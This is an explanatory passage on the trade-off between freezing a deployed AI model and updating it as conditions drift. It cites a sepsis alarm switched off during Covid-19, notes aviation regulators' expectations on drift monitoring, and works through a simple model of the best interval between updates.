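Freezing a policy can also cause harm if conditions change. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues reported in 2021 that the University of Michigan's hospital had switched off a sepsis alarm in April 2020, after the Covid-19 pandemic changed its mix of patients. The model behind the alarm had not changed, but its alerts were no longer reliable enough for the doctors to use. It was a prediction model, not a reinforcement learning agent, but a frozen policy has the same weakness.

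Aviation regulators expect makers to watch for this. The FAA requires designers of learned AI to consider the conditions the system will meet over its whole life, and the agency would handle later changes through the same safety monitoring it uses for other aircraft systems. EASA suggests that authorities ask how operators will detect and manage drift in the data. If monitoring finds a problem, the maker still has to develop and test a new version. Until that version is ready, operators either keep using the old one or do without it.

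A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose that conditions drift steadily, so that the number of extra failures per month rises by *g* every month after an update. Each update removes the effect of the drift but causes *K* extra failures on average, because some updates are faulty. If operators update every *T* months, the average number of extra failures per month is

$$\frac{K}{T}+\frac{gT}{2}$$

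which is lowest when

$$T=\sqrt{\frac{2K}{g}}$$

If one update in 20 is faulty and causes 40 extra failures before staff correct it, *K* is 2. With *g* = 1, the averages over two years are:

| Time between updates | Extra failures per month from drift | Extra failures per month from faulty updates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 6 months | 3 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| 2 months | 1 | 1 | 2 |
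| 1 month | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1 week | 0.1 | 8.7 | 8.8 |

In this example, never updating is the most dangerous choice, but weekly updates are also much worse than updates every two months. This assumes that a weekly update is as likely to be faulty as a larger one. Smaller updates might be safer, but developers would have less time to test them.

Slow approval adds to the harm from drift. If a regulator takes six months to approve each version, operators cannot update every two months, and the total rises from 2 extra failures a month to 3.3. A change plan approved in advance could remove that delay. If better testing reduced *K* from 2 to 0.5, the best interval would fall to one month and the total to 1 extra failure a month.
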